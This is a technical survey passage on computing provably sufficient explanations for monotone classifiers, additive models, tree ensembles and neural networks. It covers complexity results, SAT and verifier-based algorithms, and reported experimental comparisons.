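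The evaluation at the highest values is unnecessary for an A, because there is no better grade, but it matters for a B. A student with 8 in everything except the project, which she skipped, scores 8 and gets a B. A project mark of 10 would have given her an A, so every AXp for her B includes the missing project.

In experiments with two monotone models, one based on a neural network and one on a tree ensemble, Marques-Silva and colleagues found that evaluating the classifier took more than 99% of the running time. They also compared their exact method with Anchor, which uses sampling to look for a few feature values that nearly always preserve the prediction. On data about bankruptcy risk, Anchor called the classifier about 1,200 times per instance, against 24 for the exact method. For 64% of the bankruptcy instances and 19% of the diabetes instances, some input matched Anchor's explanation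 but got another class. Anchor does not guarantee that it excludes every such input, but its explanations were no shorter on average than the exact ones on the bankruptcy data, and about equally long on the diabetes data.

### What stays hard for monotone classifiers

Although this check is fast, finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for monotone decision trees. Listing the AXps is also hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prediction by a monotone classifier with $N$ features has more than $N/2$ AXps. They start from a propositional formula with $k$ variables and create two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The classifier accepts if both features of some pair are 1, or if the features that are 1 make every condition of the formula true.

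For the all-ones instance, each of the $k$ pairs is an AXp (unless a single variable can satisfy all the conditions, a case that is easy to rule out). Any other AXp contains at most one feature from each pair, so it describes a consistent choice of truth values that satisfies the formula. Another AXp therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A program with polynomial delay would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, because it would only have to run until it listed $k + 1$ AXps or stopped. An output-polynomial program would also do so, because if it were still running after the time it needs to list $k$ AXps, there would have to be another one. Neither program can exist unless P = NP.

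Marques-Silva and colleagues instead use the MARCO-style algorithm. In their experiments, the SAT solver took a negligible share of the time, but the predictions had only about two and nine explanations on average.

One conjecture is that computing explanations quickly requires the classifier to be monotone in every feature. A few exceptions are manageable if those features have few possible values. For example, with three yes/no features that are not monotone, a program can repeat the two evaluations for each of the eight combinations of their values.

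### Additive models

Blood pressure can be dangerous when it is very low and when it is very high, which neither a weight nor a monotone rule can express. A *generalized additive model* gives each feature a curve $f_i$ and adds up the results:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n) .$$

An additive classifier sums a value $f_i(v_i)$ for each feature and predicts one class if the total is at least 0 and the other otherwise. For an instance of the first class, the drop of a feature is $f_i(v_i)$ minus the minimum of $f_i$. Once the drops are known, sorting and listing work as they do for linear classifiers, so the running time depends on how hard it is to find the minimum of each $f_i$.

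Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, compare three kinds of curve: splines, which consist of smooth polynomial pieces, neural networks with a single input, and boosted trees, which are sums of many small trees. They also vary the features' domains:

| Domain of each feature | Kind of curve | Check and smallest AXp | Smallest CXp |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few values | any | polynomial | polynomial |
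| many whole numbers, or continuous | splines | polynomial | polynomial |
| many whole numbers, or continuous | neural networks, boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete |

If a feature takes only a few values, a program can evaluate the curve at each of them. If the curve is a cubic spline, each piece has its lowest point at an end or where its slope is zero. A neural network is harder to minimize, even with one input, because each layer can fold the line and double the number of pieces, so thirty small layers can produce a zigzag with a billion pieces.

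The result for boosted trees must depend on tests more general than the usual ones, which have the form "income below 30,000". If every test has that form, the curve is a step function that changes only at the thresholds in the trees, so evaluating one point per step finds its lowest value. Bassan and colleagues also state that their results extend to more than two classes. For smallest AXps, this can hold only with some further restriction, because the hitting-set construction for linear classifiers with many classes applies here too.

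Two possible practical remedies are to group each feature's values into bins and to round the model's coefficients. With 20 features and 256 bins each, finding the lowest point of every feature's curve takes 5,120 evaluations, whatever the curves' shapes. The guarantee then holds for the binned model. Rounding helps with probabilistic explanations, which require computing the share of matching inputs that keep the class. This is #P-complete for every model in the table, but it becomes feasible when features have few values and the coefficients are small whole numbers.

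Deciding whether a feature never affects a prediction is easier when features are continuous. With splines, it is enough to test whether the feature's curve is flat, assuming the classifier is not constant. A yes/no feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect a prediction. For example, if the weights are 4, 4 and 1 and the threshold is 4, the first two features total 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 never crosses the threshold. In general, the answer for yes/no features depends on which totals the other features can reach, and the problem is coNP-complete.

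### Neural additive models

A *neural additive model* is an additive model whose curves are small neural networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest AXp by computing the lowest points only precisely enough to sort the drops. The method lets each free feature move only a limited distance from its value in the instance, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away.

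The first stage works on each curve separately. It starts with a lower and an upper bound on the curve's lowest value, then uses a verifier, which proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs, to check whether the curve stays above the midpoint. Either result halves the interval. If one drop lies between 2.0 and 2.4 and another between 0.5 and 1.1, their order is known, and neither interval needs to be narrowed further to compare them. Separating two drops that differ by 0.01, starting from intervals of width 8, takes about ten halvings.

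The features with the smallest drops should be free, so the second stage only has to find how many. It does this by binary search on the sorted list, which takes about $\log_2 n$ queries on the full model, compared with $n$ for deletion.

Bassan and colleagues claim a logarithmic number of queries, but this depends on running the first stage in parallel, with one processor per feature. On a single processor, the number of queries in that stage grows in proportion to the number of features. The number of halvings also grows as the gaps between drops shrink, and in the worst case it is linear in the size of the model's description. Each query can still be slow because verification is NP-hard, although these networks have only one input.

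They compared the method with deletion in two orders, the order of the columns in the data and one that tries the least sensitive features first:

| Data set | Average size: new method / column order / sensitivity order | Average seconds: new method / column order / sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 / 16.6 / 16.3 | 36 / 635 / 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 / 12.4 / 3.8 | 133 / 474 / 408 |
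| FICO HELOC | 5.6 / 15.6 / 9.5 | 318 / 146 / 250 |

The explanations were much shorter in most cases, but the new method was slower than both versions of deletion on the HELOC home-equity loan data. On the Credit data, sensitivity order gave explanations very close to the smallest size.

Users usually read such a model by plotting its curves at sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, computing an explanation took five to seven seconds, but only 31% of the explanations on the Credit data and 25% on HELOC were sufficient. The explanations from sampling were also about one to two and a half features shorter on average than the correct ones.

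### Interactions between features

In an additive model, the effect of one feature can't depend on another. Developers often relax this by adding components that take two or more features. The worst case can then no longer be found one feature at a time, because when two components share a free feature, its worst value for one may not be its worst value for the other.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no features and two components, one for $x_1, x_2$ and one for $x_2, x_3$. With $x_1 = x_3 = 1$ fixed, the first component gives $-2$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $3$ if $x_2 = 1$, while the second gives $3$ and $-2$ respectively. The total is $1$ in both cases, so $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is sufficient. Adding the two components' separate worst cases gives $-4$, which wrongly suggests that the class could change.

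Even the check is hard once a component can depend on two features. Given any network of points and links, let each point be a yes/no feature, and let each link subtract 1 from the total if its two ends have different values. Finding the lowest total then means splitting the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the *maximum cut* problem, which is NP-hard.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a smallest AXp for an additive model with interactions is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is for neural networks in general, even if each component takes at most some constant number of features. Without interactions, a linear number of verifier queries is enough. The hardness proof uses formulas in disjunctive normal form whose "ands" have bounded length. Each "and" becomes a component that returns 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise,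 and the model accepts if the total is above $\tfrac12$, which happens exactly when the formula is true. Finding a short explanation for such a formula is known to be hard for the second level. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard when components take at most two features.

They propose two ways around this. The first is a stricter test, *strong sufficiency*, which allows a shared free feature to take a different value in each component. A set that passes is always sufficient, but the test rejects some sufficient sets, such as $\{x_1, x_3\}$ above. Under this test, the components' drops add up again, and an optimisation program can search for the smallest set that passes.

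The second method applies if the interactions are sparse. Components that share a feature, directly or through a chain of others, merge into one group. Different groups share no features, so their worst cases add up exactly, and the method finds a true smallest AXp. It is practical only if the groups are small, because the program has to bound the drop for every subset of a group's features. In both methods, the number of solver calls is linear in the size of the model, but each call solves an NP-hard problem.

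On nine data sets, with at most two features per component, the strict test was faster than deletion on eight, but its explanations were the shortest on only four. The sparse method gave the shortest explanations on all nine and was fastest on seven. On HELOC, its explanations contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the two versions of deletion. On bicycle rental data, allowing four features per component instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the merged groups grew and the search became much harder to finish.

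## Tree ensembles

A random forest takes a vote among its decision trees, while a boosted model adds up a number from each tree. The worst case for one tree may rule out the worst case for another, as in additive models with interactions.

In an ensemble of three trees, the first votes A if $x = 1$ and B otherwise, the second votes A if $x = 0$ and B otherwise, and the third always votes A. Every input gets two votes for A, so the only AXp is the empty set. But a program that checks each tree separately finds only one tree that is certain to vote A, which is not enough to establish a majority.

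Checking whether a set of features fixes the votes of more than half of the trees takes polynomial time, but this test is too strict, much like strong sufficiency. It rejects sufficient sets for which different trees form the majority on different inputs.

### From a formula to a vote

The forest that encodes satisfiability, described earlier, shows how simple the individual trees can be. Suppose each condition of the formula is a *clause*, an "or" of variables and negated variables, as in

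$$(x \vee y) \wedge (\neg x \vee z) \wedge (\neg y \vee \neg z) .$$

The $m = 3$ clauses become three trees, and $m - 1 = 2$ more trees always vote 0, so a majority is three of the five votes. The input $x = 1, y = 0, z = 1$ gets three votes for class 1, while the all-ones input gets two because it falsifies the last clause.

As with propositional formulas and branching programs, testing whether the empty set is sufficient decides satisfiability. Checking sufficiency for forests is therefore coNP-hard, even though the tree for a three-variable clause has only three tests and four leaves. For the same reason, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an AXp for every forest prediction unless P = NP.

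*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that deciding whether a set of features is an AXp for a random forest is *D^P*-complete. *D^P* is the class of problems that require both an NP condition and a coNP condition to hold. Here the coNP condition is that the set is sufficient. The NP condition is that the set stops being sufficient when any single feature is removed, which can be proved with one counterexample per feature.

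Their proof uses the mirror image of the clause forest. It starts from an "or" of $n$ "ands", builds one tree per "and", and adds $n - 1$ trees that always vote 1, so a single true "and" is enough for a majority. As with formulas in disjunctive normal form, the hard predictions to explain here are those of class 1, whereas in the clause forest they are those of class 0.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare single models with ensembles of them:

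| Task | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest CXp | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest AXp | NP-complete | complete for the second level | polynomial | complete for the second level |
| Count the matching inputs that keep the class | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

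*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) had already stated the second-level result for smallest AXps of forests. Bassan and colleagues report a technical gap in an earlier proof by Audemard and colleagues and give a different proof.

### The check as a SAT problem

Izza and Marques-Silva translate the check into a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample exists. Besides the fixed feature values, it has four parts:

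1. Each yes/no feature gets one variable. The thresholds in the forest divide the range of a numeric feature into intervals, and each interval gets a variable.
2. For each path, if all its tests hold, the tree casts the vote at the end of the path.
3. Each tree votes for exactly one class.
4. Some other class beats the predicted class.

The last part requires counting. Let $M$ be the number of trees, and let $l_{ik}$ be 1 if tree $i$ votes for class $k$. Then class $k$ gets more votes than the predicted class $c$ exactly when

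$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} l_{ik} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} (1 - l_{ic}) \;\geq\; M + 1 .$$

This requires at least $M + 1$ of $2M$ yes/no statements to be true, and such counting conditions have compact propositional encodings. If class $k$ wins ties against $c$, the bound is $M$. Izza and Marques-Silva let the solver pick the rival class, so they need only two conditions instead of one per rival. One covers rivals that win ties, and the other covers rivals that lose them.

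Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 votes yes if circulation is good and the arteries are blocked, or if circulation is poor and there is chest pain.

A patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 gets two votes for yes. Deletion makes one solver call per feature:

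| Feature freed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| arteries | clear arteries: trees 1 and 2 vote no | fix again |
| circulation | none | leave free |
| chest pain | no chest pain: trees 1 and 2 vote no | fix again |
| weight | none | leave free |

The AXp consists of blocked arteries and chest pain. It leaves out circulation, even though tree 3 tests it, because given these two symptoms tree 3 votes yes whether circulation is good or poor.

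### Measured times

Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, on 32 public data sets with 4 to 64 features. On a laptop with a dual-core processor, computing one AXp took less than a second on average for all but three data sets. The table shows those three and, for comparison, one data set with two classes.

| Data set | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Clauses in the formula | Average seconds | Longest time (seconds) |
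|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 14.64 |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 68,148 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 88,696 | 1.15 | 4.52 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 9,840 | 66,776 | 0.14 | 2.13 |

The number of nodes explains little of the difference in running time between forests. The vowel and magic forests are about the same size, but the vowel forest takes eight times as long. Izza and Marques-Silva find that the slowest cases have many classes. The number of features also matters, because deletion makes one call per feature. The karhunen forest needs 64 calls of about 0.04 seconds each, while the letter forest needs 16 calls of about 0.1 seconds each.

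They also timed the sampling method Anchor. The SAT method, which is exact, was faster on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average.

The experiment covers only forests that classify by counting the trees' votes. These were trained with a modified version of scikit-learn, because the standard version averages the trees' class probabilities. Explaining an unmodified scikit-learn forest requires adding up the trees' numerical outputs, as explaining boosted trees does.

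### Weighted sums

In a boosted model with two classes, the prediction typically depends on whether the sum of the trees' outputs is above zero. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to write such a model as formulas with linear arithmetic. Each tree $h$ has a numeric variable $o_h$ for its output, and each path becomes a rule that $o_h$ equals the number at the leaf if the tests on the path hold. For the sufficiency check, an *SMT solver* searches for an input that agrees with the fixed features and moves the sum to the other side of zero. SMT solvers combine a SAT solver with a procedure for linear inequalities.

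Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an arithmetic encoding of this kind for forests. It ran about as fast as earlier methods for boosted trees, and they report that a purely propositional encoding was much faster.

The check can also be done by minimising the total over all inputs with the fixed features. A *mixed-integer program*, which has both whole-number and continuous variables, can do this with a 0/1 variable for every leaf. It selects exactly one leaf per tree, allows a leaf only if all the tests on its path hold, and minimises the sum of the selected leaves' numbers. If the minimum is above zero, the fixed features guarantee the positive class.

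Solvers usually begin with an easier version of the program in which variables may take fractional values. The minimum of this version is never above the true minimum, so if it is positive, the check passes without further search.

*MaxSAT* is the optimisation version of satisfiability. Some clauses are mandatory and others carry weights, and the solver satisfies all the mandatory ones while maximising the total weight of the others it satisfies. For a boosted model, the mandatory clauses describe the trees, and the weights come from the leaf values. The solver maximises the rival class's score minus the predicted class's score, and the fixed features are sufficient if no rival can score higher than the predicted class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits this approach with making AXps of boosted trees efficient to compute.

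### Small trees and few trees

Making the trees smaller helps only when every tree has a single test. Each tree then depends on one feature, so the ensemble is an additive classifier. The check takes polynomial time, and with two classes, sorting the features by their drops gives a smallest AXp.

With two tests per tree, the check is already coNP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this from the clique problem. For a graph with $n$ vertices, their forest has a yes/no feature for each vertex, which says whether the vertex is selected, and three kinds of trees:

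- For every two vertices without a connection, $n$ identical trees vote 0 if both are selected and 1 otherwise.
- For every vertex, one tree votes 1 if it is selected.
- The remaining trees always vote 0, and there are just enough of them that class 1 needs $k$ selected vertices.

Selecting two unconnected vertices loses at least $n$ votes, as many as selecting every vertex could gain. The forest therefore returns 1 for some input exactly when the graph has $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other.

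Limiting the number of trees is more effective. Ordyniak and colleagues merge a forest into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree below every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third below every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the class that wins the vote along its path. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, the merged tree has at most $m^k$ leaves, so finding one AXp or a smallest CXp takes polynomial time for a fixed $k$. The same construction works for boosted trees if the class of each final leaf comes from the sum of the tree outputs along its path instead of a vote.

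Merging three trees with 100 leaves each gives a tree with at most a million leaves, which is manageable. For a hundred trees with eight leaves each, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Removing impossible paths can make the merged tree much smaller, but no general bound guarantees that it will be small enough.

The exponent probably cannot be avoided. A counterexample corresponds to a choice of one leaf per tree such that no two paths contradict each other and the votes produce another class. If we connect every two leaves with compatible paths, the chosen leaves form a clique. Bassan and colleagues use a reduction to the clique problem to help establish the check's exact parameterized complexity. Their result makes an algorithm with running time $f(k) \cdot n^c$ unlikely, but they point out that existing heuristics for cliques could be useful.

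They also conclude that a few deep trees are easier to handle computationally than many shallow ones. This is true of the bound, since doubling the number of leaves per tree multiplies $m^k$ by $2^k$, while doubling the number of trees squares it. But even ten trees with 20 leaves each can give about ten trillion leaves, so the guarantee covers only ensembles much smaller than those in the experiments.

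Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for one tree. If the number of trees is fixed, a program can list all the CXps in polynomial time and then use a SAT solver to find a smallest hitting set of them. Fixing the number of trees therefore lowers the problem's complexity from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP.

### Two linear models are already hard

Limiting the number of models in an ensemble doesn't help in the same way when the models are linear. Bassan and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete for an ensemble of two linear models. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, like the proof for a perceptron with a second perceptron as detector. Two models with opposite thresholds on the same weighted sum both accept only when the sum has one exact value. With five linear models, finding a smallest AXp is already hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

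A tree with $m$ leaves divides the inputs into $m$ regions, so $k$ trees produce at most $m^k$ combinations of regions. A linear model, by contrast, can have exponentially many different sums, and a second model can single out one of them.

This hardness for two models depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep track of all reachable pairs of running totals, much as in the compilation of a neuron. With many models, the problem remains hard even if the weights are small, because the clause forest can be built from linear models instead of trees. The clause $x \vee y \vee z$, for example, is the linear condition $x + y + z \geq 1$.

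### Worst cases and solver performance

Marques-Silva cites the forest experiments as evidence that logical methods can handle practical models. On the forests that Izza and Marques-Silva trained, the solver took seconds, although exponential time is possible in theory. This is consistent with the hardness proofs, which use forests whose trees encode clauses or graphs. There is no evidence that training on ordinary data produces such forests.

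But the experiments support this optimism only for models like those tested, with 100 trees of depth at most eight and no more than 64 features. By default, scikit-learn lets trees grow until their leaves contain a single class or too few examples to split, which can produce much larger trees. The times are also for finding one AXp of any size. Finding a smallest AXp requires the hitting-set loop, which may run for exponentially many rounds even if every check is fast.

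A user who wants just one explanation can set a time limit on each check. If the solver runs out of time, the deletion algorithm can treat the check as failed and keep the feature fixed. The resulting set may contain unnecessary features, but it still guarantees the prediction, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a check has passed. If the loop for a smallest AXp is interrupted, it yields only a lower bound on the size of the explanation, because none of the sets it has tried so far is sufficient.

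## Neural networks

For neural networks, verifiers check whether an explanation is sufficient. Engineers mostly use these programs to find out whether small changes to an image can alter its class. To check an explanation, one gives the verifier the region in which the fixed features keep their values and the free features vary.

### How a verifier performs the check

Most of these networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The verifier tries to prove that the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the region.

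A network with two features between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs is enough to show the steps. It predicts class A if

$$0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) > 0$$

and class B otherwise. The instance $x = y = 0.5$ has the score 0.6 and gets class A. To check whether $\{x\}$ is sufficient, the verifier fixes $x$ at 0.5 and lets $y$ range from 0 to 1. Each ReLU then outputs something between 0 and 0.5. If both output 0.5, the score is $-0.4$, so this simple bound doesn't settle the question. In fact the two units can never both be positive, but the bound treats them separately.

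The verifier can now split the problem on the sign of $x - y$. If $x \geq y$, the second unit outputs 0, and if $x < y$, the first unit outputs 0. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, so both halves get class A and $\{x\}$ is sufficient. The empty set is not sufficient, because $x = 1, y = 0$ gives a score of $-0.4$.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For $z$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never exceeds the line $(z + 0.5)/2$. If we add the lines for both units, $x$ and $y$ cancel out and leave 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1. Modern verifiers compute such linear bounds for every layer and split only when the bounds are too loose to give a proof.

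*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the full procedure, called *branch and bound*. For each subproblem, the verifier searches for a counterexample and computes a bound. If neither settles the subproblem, the verifier picks a unit whose input can still be positive or negative and splits the subproblem in two, one for each sign. Once every unit is decided, the network is linear on what remains of the region, so the procedure always finishes in principle. But $k$ undecided units can lead to $2^k$ subproblems, which is more than a billion for $k = 30$. In practice, users set a time limit, so the check can pass, fail with a counterexample, or remain undecided.

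No known method avoids the exponential worst case. For yes/no features, a ReLU that adds up $k$ features and subtracts $k - 1$ outputs 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. One layer of such units can therefore represent any "or" of "ands", and checking sufficiency for those formulas is coNP-complete. Finding a smallest AXp is even harder. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a network's prediction has an AXp with at most $k$ features is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even if verification were instant, finding a smallest AXp would require a search over sets of features, which is already NP-hard for a single decision tree. The tools for neural networks are therefore designed to find minimal explanations.

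### Free features that can move only a little

Almost all of these tools also weaken the guarantee. They let a free feature move only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its value in the instance, so a set $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \notin \mathcal{X}} (|x_i - v_i| \leq \varepsilon)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

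The smaller region makes the bounds tighter and leaves fewer units undecided. Fixing more features still preserves the guarantee, so deletion and hitting-set duality work as before.

But the explanation now covers only inputs near the one being explained. In the small network with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $x$ and $y$ can differ by at most 0.5, so the score stays at 0.1 or above and the only AXp is the empty set. This shows only that neither feature can change the class within that region. Outside it, the input $x = 0.9, y = 0.1$ gets class B.

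For images, the distances are often tiny. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a free pixel can change by at most two of its 255 brightness steps, so the verifier doesn't check what happens if the pixel turns from black to white. An ordinary AXp holds for every image with the same fixed pixels, but an $\varepsilon$-explanation covers only nearby images, and an image further away can share all the fixed pixels and get another class. Marques-Silva raised the same objection to LIME and SHAP.

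### One query per pixel

VeriX, a tool from 2023, applies the deletion algorithm with a verifier. It makes one query per feature, so a handwritten digit from MNIST takes 784 queries. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measures how VeriX scales on digits resized from 10 × 10 pixels (100 queries) to 50 × 50 (2,500 queries). The paper's own method computes a different type of explanation with a single query, and its running time grows more slowly than VeriX's as the image gets larger. Its running time grows faster than VeriX's as layers are added, because the difficulty of the single query increases more quickly than that of VeriX's many small ones.

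*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduces VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ frees batches of features by binary search and tries features in a better order. For each feature, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that feature varies, then starts with the features whose bound is highest. De Palma and colleagues tested both methods' orders on traffic signs, using a network with two hidden layers of ten units. Explanations averaged 737 features with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s.

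### Checking a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each query needs by merging units that behave similarly. The merged network outputs a range for each class instead of a single number, and the range always contains the original network's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original.

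If the check fails, the algorithm runs an input that seems to change the class through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. In the small network, with $x$ fixed, both ReLUs range from 0 to 0.5, so they look like good candidates for merging. The merged unit counts twice, which again gives a lower bound of $-0.4$ that no real input reaches. Splitting the unit restores the original network.

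The method finds the same minimal explanation as deletion. It reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. The gain is clearer under a time limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, where the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion on the original network. Bassan and colleagues also tested the sampling method Anchor, which took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10 were sufficient.

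### Freeing many features at once

A program can't test all features in parallel and then free every one that passes. In the small network, $x$ can be free if $y$ is fixed, and $y$ can be free if $x$ is fixed, but freeing both allows class B. The program can safely fix every feature that fails, because if freeing a feature on top of those already free leads to a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed whatever else the program frees later.

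*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) avoids this by using the verifier's linear bounds directly. Within the region, they replace the network with a linear function that is never greater than the predicted class's lead. As in a linear classifier, each feature has a drop, and the program can free any set of features whose drops add up to no more than the slack. With two classes, sorting finds the largest such set. With more classes, each rival has its own slack and finding the largest set is NP-hard, so *FAME* picks features one at a time. At each step it computes the largest share of any rival's slack that each feature would use, and picks the feature for which this share is smallest.

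The linear bounds are loose if too many features vary. FAME therefore first assumes that at most $m$ features differ from the instance, for each possible $m$, and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the bounds for the region in which the freed features and at most $m$ others vary. In the small network, letting both features vary guarantees only $-0.4$, so FAME can free nothing. If only one feature varies at a time, the guaranteed score is 0.1 and FAME can free one of them. (The printed pseudocode tests the size of the batch before adding a feature, so it would wrongly free both.)

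The result is always sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to these bounds, because loose bounds can make an unnecessary feature look necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues measure how far it could be from a truly minimal explanation. They first look for a counterexample for each remaining feature, and every feature with one must stay. The explanation contains at most as many unnecessary features as there are features without a counterexample. VeriX+ with an exact verifier then checks which of those can be removed.

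The table gives the average number of features and the average time for four networks:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | Candidates for removal | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 44 | 224 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 104 | 114 (34 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 12 | 333 (9 s) |
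| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 220 | 322 (138 s) |

The gap measure is very conservative. For the last network, it allows for up to 220 unnecessary features, but the exact verifier ran for about 130 seconds and found none to remove. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but this isn't true for the third network.

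These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have ten units per hidden layer. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a *residual network*, in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$. On this network, VeriX+ with the exact verifier ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. They report a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure. This is hard to reconcile with the 476, because the procedure's final step can only free more pixels.

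### When the verifier runs out of time

As with tree ensembles, a feature stays fixed if its query times out, even though it may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues report that computing provably minimal explanations has been practical only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, every feature in the explanation may be there only because its query timed out.

Their *verifier-optimal* explanations mark these features separately, dividing all features into three groups: those that the verifier has proved can be free together, those with a counterexample, and undecided ones. Undecided features also stay free in later queries. This enlarges the region, which makes counterexamples easier to find for the features that follow, and a query ends as soon as it finds one. If the verifier never times out, the result is an ordinary minimal $\varepsilon$-explanation.

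De Palma and colleagues compared the two approaches with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The smaller of their two networks has three layers and 24,600 ReLUs, and the larger has seven layers, 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. (These counts are for colour images the size of those in CIFAR-10, and MNIST images are smaller.) The table gives averages:

| Network and data | $\varepsilon$ | Images | Standard: features kept, time | Verifier-optimal: with counterexample + undecided, time |
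|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 10 | 248, 45 minutes | 160 + 94, 10 minutes |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 461, 2.5 hours | 210 + 252, 19 minutes |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 3 | 452, 4 hours | 207 + 249, 74 minutes |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3 | 731, 7.1 hours | 467 + 266, 1.8 hours |

The standard runs found no counterexamples, so none of the features they kept is known to be necessary. On MNIST, the larger network's explanations fix more than half of the image. The verifier-optimal explanations are less than 3% larger, but only some of their pixels have counterexamples. For one digit, De Palma and colleagues show that these pixels mark where a few strokes would turn it into another digit.

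However, a counterexample is weaker evidence that a feature is needed here than in an ordinary minimal explanation, because it only shows that the class can change if the feature varies together with the undecided ones. Once the undecided features are fixed, the feature may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features where this happens. The standard run keeps features 6, 7 and 9, and the verifier proves that feature 8 can be free along with the first five. The verifier-optimal run leaves the undecided feature 7 free, finds a counterexample for feature 8, and therefore keeps it. The resulting explanation doesn't satisfy their formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot prove any further feature free, although they state that their algorithm always returns an explanation that does.

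That algorithm, FAVEX, can compute both kinds of explanation, and it adds three ideas to binary search:

- **Switching to single features.** Binary search wastes queries if most features have to stay fixed. FAVEX stops using it the first time a single feature fails.
- **Reusing splits.** Consecutive queries differ by only a few features, so the verifier starts from the subproblems into which it divided the previous query.
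- **A narrower search for counterexamples.** The search starts at the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous query, and varies only the new feature.

For a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, these ideas together reduced the average time from 477 seconds with binary search to 30 seconds. On the seven-layer MNIST network, computing verifier-optimal explanations took 9,165 seconds with binary search, 7,980 with one feature at a time and 4,447 with FAVEX. Reusing splits no longer helped on this network, probably because with so many units to choose from, a split that settles one query is unlikely to be useful for the next.

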